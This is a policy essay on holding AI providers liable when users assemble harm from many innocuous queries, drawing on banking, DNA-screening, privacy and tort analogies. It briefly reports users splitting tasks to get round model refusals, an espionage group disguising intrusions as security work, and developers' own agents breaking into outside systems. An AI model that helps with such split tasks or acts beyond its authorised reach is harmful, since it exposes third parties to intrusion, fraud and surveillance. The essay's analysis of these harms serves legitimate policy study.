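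Estimates of the burden of suspicious-activity reports vary widely. In 2020 FinCEN estimated that the reports took institutions 5.4 million hours a year and cost them $206 million, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to Update Methodology for Calculating Regulatory Burden of SARs* (2020). Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares FinCEN's figure of 1.98 hours per report with the Bank Policy Institute's 21.41 hours. For 4.8 million reports, the totals would be about 9.5 million and 103 million hours. The higher figure comes from a Bank Policy Institute (2024) survey of 15 large banks, which probably have more complicated cases than most and want lighter rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of complying with the whole regime at $59 billion, but took that number from a study by a company that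 sells compliance products.

The cash reports seem less worthwhile. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main search system to open only about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Inflation is part of the reason. Adjusted for inflation, the 1972 limit of $10,000 would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and a limit at that level would have removed at least 90 percent of the reports.

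GAO also found problems with adding transactions together. Because banks read the rules differently, some record the identity of everyone who hands over cash, others start at $500, and others wait until the amount passes $10,000. One large bank had come across combined reports that named more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that such reports can mix unrelated people and hide the money trail. A provider that linked AI accounts too readily would create the same problem for its reviewers.

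The government now wants fewer reports. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting institutions concentrate on higher-risk activity. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds and more lenient treatment of long-standing customers. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

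### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If they find a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. A customer might split a sequence into short pieces or spread an order across several suppliers so that no company sees the whole.

Policymakers have responded mainly by asking suppliers to check shorter pieces. A 2024 US framework initially applied to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a planned reduction to 50 in October 2026. There are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 nucleotides, so even a piece that short is often enough to identify the organism it came from. A supplier can therefore catch some divided orders without keeping track of earlier ones. The same approach would not work on the surveillance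 contractor's queries, because a one-sentence summary of a post doesn't show what file it will end up in.

Suppliers can also review a customer's past orders if they have kept the records. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common protocol that includes keeping records for at least eight years. Some AI providers keep customers' queries for 30 days. Long storage is easier to justify for DNA orders because they are much rarer and shorter than conversations with a model and usually reveal less about the customer's private life.

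No company can look back over orders that went to its competitors. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers to test their screening, and 36 filled the order. Better checks at each company would help, but a buyer can shop around and needs only one careless supplier for each piece. Suppliers are reluctant to show rivals what their customers are working on, though a central service can now check encrypted orders from many companies without reading them. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

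The rules remain weaker than those for banks. The American framework required scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, just as this requirement was taking effect, an executive order told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement. Under the order, grant recipients who break the new terms could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which would punish the buyer rather than the supplier. Britain issued guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024, but it is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen. At that point no general legal duty to screen was in force in the United States, Britain or the EU.

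In this field the supplier checks orders, mostly one at a time, and usually because it has agreed to. Neither the American framework nor the British guidance made it a crime to split an order.

### Privacy budgets

Statistical databases answer questions about groups, but a few harmless answers can together expose an individual. Suppose a hospital reports that 412 of its patients have HIV, and then that 411 patients other than Mr Jones have it. Each number is an ordinary statistic, but together they show that Mr Jones has HIV.

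Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, deals with this by adding random noise to each answer and tracking how much the answers reveal. Adding or removing Mr Jones's record can change the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures the answer's privacy loss. At ε = 0.01 this factor is about 1.01, so seeing the answer can multiply someone's odds that Mr Jones is in the database by at most about 1.01. This is the same kind of update as in the earlier example of a provider assessing an account. At that ε, the usual method gives a simple count that is off by about 100 on average, which matters little in a census but a lot in a village clinic.

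The costs of separate answers add up. By simple addition, k queries cost k × ε, so 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01 cost 100. That is no protection at all, since e^100 is a number with 44 digits. But simple addition assumes the worst case, in which every answer points the same way. In practice the noise makes some answers point towards the truth about Mr Jones and others away from it, and much of this cancels out. The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, takes account of the cancelling:

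ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

Here δ (delta) is roughly the small chance that the answers reveal more than ε_total. With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-6, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.01, so the total is about 6.3.

| Queries at ε = 0.01 | Cost by simple addition | Cost by advanced composition (δ = 10^-6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
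| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |

Both columns are valid upper limits, so the database holder can use the lower one. A privacy loss of 6.3 is still large, because it would let someone multiply the odds by more than 500, raising a suspicion from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20.

The holder of the database has to set a total budget, add up how much of it the answers use, and stop answering or answer less precisely when it runs out. Nobody needs to know who asked a question or why. If the holder counts everyone's answers against the same budget, a user gains nothing by opening 50 accounts. No one breaks a law by using up the budget, but honest researchers who arrive late may get no answers.

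The privacy budget should last as long as the data do, because people keep the answers they have already received. Some data holders have been less strict. In 2017, researchers found that Apple's system for collecting statistics from Mac computers allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 a day and renewed the budget daily. By simple addition, that permits 5,840 in a year. A similar problem arises when two holders have records on the same person, since the losses add up even if neither holder knows about the other.

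### Can a provider add up answers?

A bank can add up a customer's deposits and see that they exceed $10,000 without knowing what the money is for, because one dollar is like another. A database holder can likewise record a privacy loss of 0.01 for an answer without asking how it will be used. The harm from a model's answers has no such unit. A phishing kit that already has a fake login page gains nothing from a second one, but a single email may complete it. A marketing department could request the same million summaries as the contractor and discard the names without harming anyone.

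A regulator could still set a limit on something countable, such as queries per account per day. The $10,000 limit doesn't measure harm either; it only determines which transactions are reported to the government. But a limit of 1,000 queries a day would have missed the average account in Alibaba's and Xiaomi's copying campaigns and caught many firms that process invoices. The contractor could have stayed under it by spreading the job over 40 days.

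Privacy budgets also fit this case poorly because they protect people whose records the holder controls, and they make answers less accurate. The contractor brought its own posts and paid for accurate summaries, so a provider that added noise to its answers would spoil them for every customer. To count each query against the privacy budgets of the people it concerns, the provider would also need an index of everyone its customers mention, the same index it would need to answer access requests. The idea fits distillation better, because there the provider is protecting something of its own. When Anthropic withholds its models' reasoning, it reduces how much each answer reveals, but it has no equivalent of ε to measure how much a copier has collected.

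### What carries over

Congress could create **an offence of splitting**, making it a crime to divide a task in order to get past a model's safeguards. The offence wouldn't require a unit of harm, and prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for the final damage. But purpose would be hard to prove. Ratzlaf heard about the reporting rule from a casino official and then went from bank to bank. A refusal by the model could be similar evidence. Purpose would be easier to prove than usual for the Iranian developer, who split up his phishing project after Claude's refusals. The contractor would not be guilty of this offence, since it didn't divide the posts to get past a safeguard.

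Such an offence would also catch people like Ginsburg's shopkeeper. A security tester who is repeatedly blocked by an oversensitive filter may split a legitimate task into smaller queries to get it done. The history of structuring seizures suggests that the offence should require an unlawful aim as well as an intention to avoid the safeguard. That would make prosecutions harder, and it would do nothing about gangs abroad.

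**A duty to add up what is known** would suit providers better than a duty to discover everything. Just as a bank must combine transactions, a provider would have to combine queries that it knew were made by or for the same user, wherever in the company that knowledge was held. On its own, this duty would reward providers for knowing little. Banks can't easily take advantage of this because other rules require them to verify their customers' identities and keep records. The rule for casinos goes further and treats a casino as knowing whatever any employee knows, including what an employee learns by examining its records, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *§ 1021.313*.

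The counting period also matters, because a daily total would include the contractor's whole job but miss a user who worked slowly. The definition of structuring has no time limit, and banks have to report structuring only when they have reason to suspect it. A provider could likewise combine an automatic count over a short period with records kept longer for accounts that already look suspicious.

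**Pooled reporting** helps when a user goes to several companies, a gap that neither of these can close. Ratzlaf's banks each saw one cheque, but an investigator with access to all their records could have seen the series. FinCEN holds reports from about 335,000 institutions and other filers in one database, which 464 agencies can search. Banks may also share suspicions directly with one another, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. However, FinCEN counts only about 65,000 suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025 that mentioned such sharing, or 1.4 percent of the total. AI companies already exchange tips informally, as OpenAI did with Anthropic about the political posts in Kenya.

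Proposals to copy the banks' reporting system for AI would have to deal with its incentives. A bank risks a penalty for failing to file a required report and rarely suffers for filing an unnecessary one, so it tends to file. An AI provider in the same position would send the government large numbers of reports about honest customers, and these would contain their questions and drafts instead of account numbers. In the surveillance example, the report would also go to the government whose agency had ordered the files.

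## When is the provider liable for what a user assembles?

A user who builds something harmful out of a model's answers is the obvious person to hold responsible, and the law gives victims and prosecutors several ways to do it. Often they can't reach the user, so they turn to the provider. A victim can sue the provider for negligence, for helping the user's wrongdoing, for supplying a defective product or for conducting a dangerous activity. All of these claims are harder to win when each query was harmless on its own.

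### The user's own liability

A user who breaks into a network commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One who passes off a chatbot as a real person to take money from lonely people is probably committing fraud. Victims can sue the user in tort, the civil law of wrongful injuries, and the provider can sue for breach of contract if the user broke its usage policy. Dividing the work into small queries is no defence, because a court looks at what the user did with the answers.

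Recovering compensation from the user is harder. The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked would have to sue people nobody has named, and US courts generally can't hear claims against a foreign state for spying. A customer of the dating apps who spent a modest sum on coins is unlikely to hire a lawyer in China to get it back. A small contractor may go bankrupt before paying.

If the user is a government agency, it may be immune from suit. People can sue the US federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it, and a contractor can sometimes share the government's immunity for work that the government validly authorised. Even without immunity, the agency may not have committed a tort, because the tort of intrusion upon seclusion covers prying into private matters, and US courts rarely apply it to reading what people have published.

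A provider's contract may require a business customer to reimburse the provider for claims arising from misuse. That would shift the cost back to the customer, but only if the customer can pay.

### Negligence

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A claimant has to show that the provider owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm.

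Providers have published so much about how people misuse their models that foreseeability is easy to prove. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that the companies that warn most honestly also create the most evidence against themselves, and expect company lawyers to push for less candour. A provider's lawyers can also cite the warnings in its defence, arguing that such frequent warnings show it took the dangers seriously.

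Duty is a bigger obstacle, because negligence law protects people mainly from physical injury and property damage. Much aggregate harm is purely economic or emotional, such as lost savings or the distress of being watched, and the law imposes a duty to avoid causing such harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". In one of his examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, and under current doctrine nobody is liable to the consumer in negligence.

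Courts are also reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in Tarasoff (1976), holding that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone a patient has threatened. But the therapist had a close relationship with the patient and learned of the danger from him, whereas a provider has only the contractor's account number and 40,000 requests for summaries.

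Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. This could help the victims of the espionage campaign, because a person who tested stolen logins and sorted stolen data for the group could well have committed a crime. It would not help the people in the contractor's files, because a person who summarised 25 public posts would have done nothing wrong.

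He also proposes letting victims take a case to a jury by showing that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without separate evidence that the developer was careless. That would spare them the cost of proving what went wrong inside the company. But in the surveillance example the model worked correctly, summarising the posts as asked.

A victim who proves that the provider was careless must also prove that the carelessness made a difference. The provider can argue that if it had closed the contractor's account, the contractor would have finished the job with a competitor's model or an open one on its own computers. That argument is a poor moral excuse but a real difficulty in a lawsuit about a failure to stop someone. The argument is weaker where the user needed the most capable model available, as some intruders may.

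### How much checking is reasonable?

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

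Suppose reviewing a flagged account costs a provider $50 and would prevent $100,000 of harm if the flag is correct. The expected saving is then $100,000 times the chance that the flag is correct.

| Chance that the flag is correct | Expected saving per review | Worth $50? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $500 | Yes |
| 1 in 480 | about $208 | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 | Break-even |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 | No |
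| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | No |

The last row shows what a provider would achieve by reviewing accounts at random if one in 10,000 were harmful. A court could hardly call a provider careless for not reviewing accounts this way. The second row uses the earlier estimate for the Magnet detector. By this test, a provider that had such a detector and ignored its flags would be careless, even though nearly all the flags are wrong.

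The standard of care therefore depends partly on how accurate detectors are, and it rises as they improve. A provider can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors do no better. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other tugs had them.

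If a provider has to choose between a cautious detector and a more sensitive one, a court should look at the extra flags the sensitive one raises. On the imagined service with a million accounts, Magnet would find 30 more harmful accounts than the detector that judged each session alone, but would raise about 17,900 more flags. About one in 600 of those extra flags is correct, so reviewing each one saves around $168 on average. By this test, the provider should use the more sensitive detector.

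All of this depends on putting the total harm at $100,000, which would be $5 for each of the 20,000 people in the agency's files. At $500 each, the total would be $10 million, and it would be worth spending up to $2,000 to review a flag even if only one flag in 5,000 was right. There is no agreed price for being in a secret file, so lawyers on each side could choose one that made the formula give the answer they wanted.

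The $50 cost of a review is also too low, because it leaves out the harm to honest customers of having a stranger read their text. With one correct flag in 480, reviews stop being worthwhile if that harm is valued at more than about $160 per honest customer. They also stop being worthwhile if reviewers would recognise only one surveillance project in ten from its neutral summaries, because the saving per review then falls from $208 to $21, less than the $50 cost.

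### Aiding and abetting

A person who helps someone commit a wrong can share liability for it, but usually has to know roughly what is going on. In Halberstam v. Welch (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington applied this rule to Linda Hamilton, who lived with a burglar and did his paperwork. She denied knowing about the burglaries, but the court held her liable for a murder he committed during one, because she had helped him for years and must have known he was doing something illegal.

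The US Supreme Court built on that case in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for knowingly letting the group's supporters use their platforms. The court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had treated these users like everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. Liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. An AI provider that does not know about the contractor's project knows even less than those companies did.

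Cox v. Sony, decided in 2026, makes such claims harder still, at least in copyright law. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing pirated songs, and Cox let most of those subscribers stay online. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended that infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. To prove intent, a plaintiff must show that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

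If courts applied that reasoning generally, a provider could identify the contractor, leave the account open and still avoid liability. But state courts deciding ordinary tort claims don't have to follow it, because Cox is about copyright and Taamneh is about a terrorism statute.

Older criminal cases leave more room to argue from a pattern. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy, even if they knew what the goods were for. Three years later, it upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company that sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. The total quantity was evidence of illegal use that no single order could have provided. The Court also relied on the fact that morphine, unlike sugar, was dangerous and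 legally restricted.

The court in Taamneh mentioned Direct Sales as the kind of case in which a supplier might be liable. Code for breaking into computers is closer to the morphine sold in that case, while one-sentence summaries of social media posts are closer to an ordinary good like sugar. The contractor made 40,000 requests for summaries, which is a large quantity, but honest customers buy more than that every day.

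Aiding and abetting also requires an underlying wrong. If the agency and the contractor have broken no law, the provider can't be liable for helping them, however much it knew.

### Defective products

Under product liability, a person injured by a defective product can recover without proving that the maker was negligent. In the United States, it is still unclear whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, and the parties later agreed to settle.

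The contractor's victims would also have to identify a defect. Their best argument is probably that the provider designed its service badly by having it check each query alone when it could compare them. Many American courts judge a design by weighing its risks and benefits against those of a safer alternative, so this argument again depends on the cost of a review.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate provisions for developers and for deployers, meaning those who put an AI system to use. According to a committee summary, it would let the federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective designs and failures to warn. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it "contrary to its intended use". A contractor could reply that the provider intends customers to use the system to summarise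 text.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This would help victims, because the provider holds the logs. A company also can't reduce its liability merely because a third party, such as an intruder, contributed to harm that a defect caused.

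But the directive covers only some kinds of harm to individuals, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to their property, and loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If an intruder wiped someone's family photos, that person might have a claim. Purely economic losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves, so someone who lost savings to fraud or appears in a surveillance file wouldn't have a claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

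### Whose words are the answers?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a social network from liability for most of what its users post. VandeHei and Allen think AI providers are unlikely to be able to rely on this defence, because an AI model writes its own answers.

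A Munich court reached a similar conclusion under German law in June, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries at the top of its search results (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier likens an AI that rewrites other people's words to a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints, rather than to a phone company, which isn't responsible for what callers say.

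Whether the provider is the author of its model's answers matters most when a single answer does the damage. Schneier mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google because its AI summary falsely called him a sex offender. The contractor's summaries are accurate and defame no one. Even if the provider is the author of all 40,000 answers, as a newspaper is of its articles, it didn't write the files the contractor assembled from them. Its role in the project is more like a phone company's.

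Under a 2025 California law, a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. But a provider accused of harm that a user assembled from many queries wouldn't need that argument, because it would blame the user.

### Strict liability

Some activities are so dangerous that anyone who does them must pay for the harm they cause, even if they took every precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, gives the example of keeping a tiger. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. He argues that some risk to computer systems will always remain, because AI developers themselves say that their safeguards are imperfect and that the models are getting better at hacking.

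Porcaro suggests that courts might hold the company that hosts a model and the user "jointly and severally liable". A victim could then collect the full amount from either, and whoever paid could try to recover a share from the other. The victim could collect from the company even if the user was anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. Juries also wouldn't have to read research on detectors to decide how much monitoring was reasonable.

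He acknowledges that the claim might fail. Courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for activities that threaten physical harm, whereas most intrusions cause financial loss or data theft. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, particularly where a cyberattack leads to physical damage, and that state legislatures could adopt the same model.

American courts also usually require the activity to be uncommon, and using an AI model is now common. The comparison with dynamite is strongest for models that can break into networks. It is much weaker for a model that summarises posts, because the danger comes entirely from what the contractor does with the summaries. A court would have to decide whether the dangerous activity is running the model, which the provider does, or running a surveillance project, which it does not.

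Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to prove fault, but they still have to prove a legal injury. If American law doesn't treat a file of public posts as an injury, the 20,000 people recover nothing under this rule either.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make providers withhold useful abilities. A provider that sells help with computer security would pay for every intrusion its model assisted, but would not collect the money other companies save when the model finds their weaknesses before attackers do. It might stop offering the help to anyone. Negligence law can take those benefits into account. Kahn lists further risks, including less open-source development and AI companies moving into their customers' lines of business. The second could happen because a provider that has to pay for its customers' conduct might well prefer to replace them.

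### The reward for not looking

A provider that is liable only for what it knows gains by not looking for harm, and the earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how much. On the service with a million accounts, suppose the 100 harmful ones each cause $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. Magnet would flag 75 of them along with about 35,700 honest accounts, and reviewing every flag would cost roughly $1.8 million. Suppose also that reviews always stop the harm and that every victim sues successfully where the liability rule allows it.

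| What the provider is liable for | Cost if it ignores the flags | Cost if it reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| Only harm it knew about | $0 | $1.8 million |
| Harm that reasonable checks would have prevented | $7.5 million | $1.8 million |
| All harm | $10 million | $4.3 million |

If liability requires knowledge, the provider saves $1.8 million by not reviewing the flags. Reviewing them would also expose it to new claims, because a reviewer who reads a harmful account and mistakenly clears it creates evidence that the company knew. Under either of the other rules, reviewing the flags is much cheaper than not reviewing them. The provider pays $4.3 million in the bottom row because it still owes $2.5 million for the 25 harmful accounts the detector missed.

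Online services faced the same problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe wasn't responsible for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because CompuServe hadn't reviewed the newsletter. Four years later, another court held that Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous post about a brokerage firm, partly because Prodigy did try to moderate its message boards. Congress responded with Section 230, which let companies moderate without becoming liable for what they missed, but also protected companies that hardly moderated at all.

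Existing law punishes some deliberate ignorance. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. A provider may be certain that some of its million customers are misusing its model, but the chance that any one account is doing so might be only 1 in 10,000, which is too low to meet this test. The probability becomes high only after somebody links the account's queries, so a provider that never links them can avoid being wilfully blind.

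### Changing the incentive

Legislators could make providers liable for what they should have known as well as what they knew. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, and it corresponds to the middle row of the table. A provider would then gain nothing by deleting its logs or switching off its detector. But a judge sees the case after someone has picked the 40,000 relevant queries out of millions and explained what they were for, which makes almost any project look obvious. To correct for this, courts would need the provider's detection and false-alarm figures.

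**A safe harbour** would protect a provider from liability if it monitors to an agreed standard, even when it misses something. The provider would know in advance what it had to do, and could investigate its own customers without each mistake becoming evidence for a lawsuit. But the victims of the 25 accounts that a good detector misses would get nothing from the provider.

Since 1998, a safe harbour in US copyright law has let internet providers limit their liability for customers' piracy if, among other things, they have and reasonably enforce a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In Cox, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the company should win but objected that the majority had left providers with little reason to use the safe harbour. If they aren't liable without it, they don't need its protection. An AI safe harbour would have the same weakness as long as negligence and aiding-and-abetting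 claims remain so hard to win.

Strict liability more completely removes the provider's incentive to stay ignorant, because liability no longer depends on what it knew. It also lets the provider, which knows its detector best, decide how many flags to review.

However, these remedies all depend on victims suing. With the figures in the table, ignoring the flags is cheaper for the provider if fewer than about a quarter of victims sue and win, under strict liability as well as negligence. A company that loses its customer data will probably investigate, but the people in a secret file won't, because they don't know about it. Courts can award punitive damages on top of the actual loss, which could make up for some of the missing claims, but as VandeHei and Allen observe, those usually depend on whether the company knew of the danger. This again gives providers a reason not to look.

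### Florida against OpenAI

A state can sue without waiting for each victim to come forward. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 after an investigation he had widened to include possible criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A federal judge has sent the case, which includes consumer-protection claims, back to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

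Florida also wants a court to declare ChatGPT and Altman a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, and states have used the doctrine against opioid makers. It could suit aggregate harm unusually well, because the state can sue over the total effect without building a separate case for each person affected. Critics of such lawsuits say this makes the doctrine almost limitless.

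On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems. The motion also uses the company's calls for regulation against it, stating that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". VandeHei and Allen describe this use of a company's candour as evidence against it. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

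Private lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University come closer to the question of liability for pieces that are harmless on their own. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI responds that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

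If the court accepts that supplying facts can't create liability, the contractor's provider would be even safer, since its summaries are factual too. If the court lets the cases proceed, it may have to decide how much a provider should infer from a series of questions. The shooting cases are easier for victims in one respect, because death is clearly a harm that tort law covers.

Uthmeier is also asking for a new state law. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. The law would need to define "take part" carefully, because almost any service that a criminal uses contributes something.

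### The push in the Senate

At a hearing on 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators were responding to a series of hacks by AI agents that the developers themselves, not customers, were running. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that AI companies should answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

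Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have since introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

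This test would greatly change liability for intrusions assembled from small queries. The developer would have to know what the agent can do, which it measures before release, but not what a particular customer plans. A company in Anthropic's position could not defend itself by saying that each of GTG-1002's requests looked like ordinary security work. It would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable, and an obvious question would be whether they included any way of linking requests. The bill wouldn't help the people in the contractor's files, because nobody hacked anything to make those files.

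Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal hacking law may be hard to apply to AI because prosecutors must prove intent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue AI developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act already allows some victims of hacking to sue, but it expressly excludes claims about negligently designed software. Ohm also recommended strict liability, though only for serious injury or death. That limit would avoid the weakness in Porcaro's argument but leave out most of the aggregate harms documented so far.

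Other proposals are less developed. Senators have discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In October Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, including people who never had a contract with the provider, to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). It is doubtful that any of this will pass. Roll Call notes that Hawley disagrees with the White House and much of his own party, and most Republicans at his hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

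### Liability without regulation

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but thinks relying on lawsuits alone would be a mistake. Society depends on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and the prospect of being sued discourages them from investigating and publishing what they find. He calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before anything goes wrong, that developers are looking for risks and reducing them.

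His argument is especially strong for aggregate harm. A chemical company's neighbours can test the river, but only the provider, and sometimes the cloud platform, can link a user's queries. If fear of lawsuits stops those companies from looking, nobody else can do it. Better liability rules can reduce that fear or turn it into a reason to look, but people won't sue if they don't know they have been harmed.

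Porcaro answers that legislators have been too slow to justify waiting for a complete system of regulation, and that courts can make companies pay now. The two positions are compatible, because an inspector can find out whether a provider is ignoring its flags, but an inspection doesn't compensate a company whose network has already been broken into.

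## Who should have to identify, watch and report?

Lawsuits do little for people who don't know they are in a secret file, so legislators would have to require someone to act earlier. That duty could fall on the provider, the user, the intermediary, or a new body that collects warnings from several providers.

### Four places for a duty

A provider could be required to link its customers' queries and review the accounts that look suspicious. This would work fairly well against someone like the Iranian phishing developer, because the pieces of a phishing kit make a recognisable whole. It would work badly against the surveillance contractor, who came through a cloud platform that may hold the only copy of the traffic. Even with the traffic, a reviewer would find 40,000 neutral summaries. On the imagined service with a million accounts, reviewing every flag would cost $1.8 million, or $1.80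 per account, which the provider could add to its prices. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because the provider would have to keep records on everyone, and its staff would open about 35,700 honest accounts to find 75 harmful ones.

A rule could require anyone running a large job to declare its purpose, keep logs and let an inspector examine the results. An inspector who opened the contractor's database would see 20,000 files with names on them and wouldn't need to infer anything from the queries. The contractor would also have to either admit in its declaration that it was compiling files on people or lie.

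But inspectors can't visit everyone. Suppose they visit one in a hundred of these customers, and the contractor expects to make $200,000 from the job. The penalty would have to be more than $20 million for the expected loss to exceed the gain, and a small firm couldn't pay that. So inspectors would have to choose whom to visit, perhaps using the platforms' records of who sends the most queries. Even then, a criminal gang abroad would ignore the duty.

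An intermediary could be required to identify its customers, ask whom they are working for, and pass warnings to the provider. In the surveillance example, if the contractor answered honestly about whom it was working for, the agency's name would appear in someone else's records for the first time. Checking the contractor's identity would achieve little, since it never hid its name. Identity checks are more useful against banned customers who come back and resellers with thousands of false accounts.

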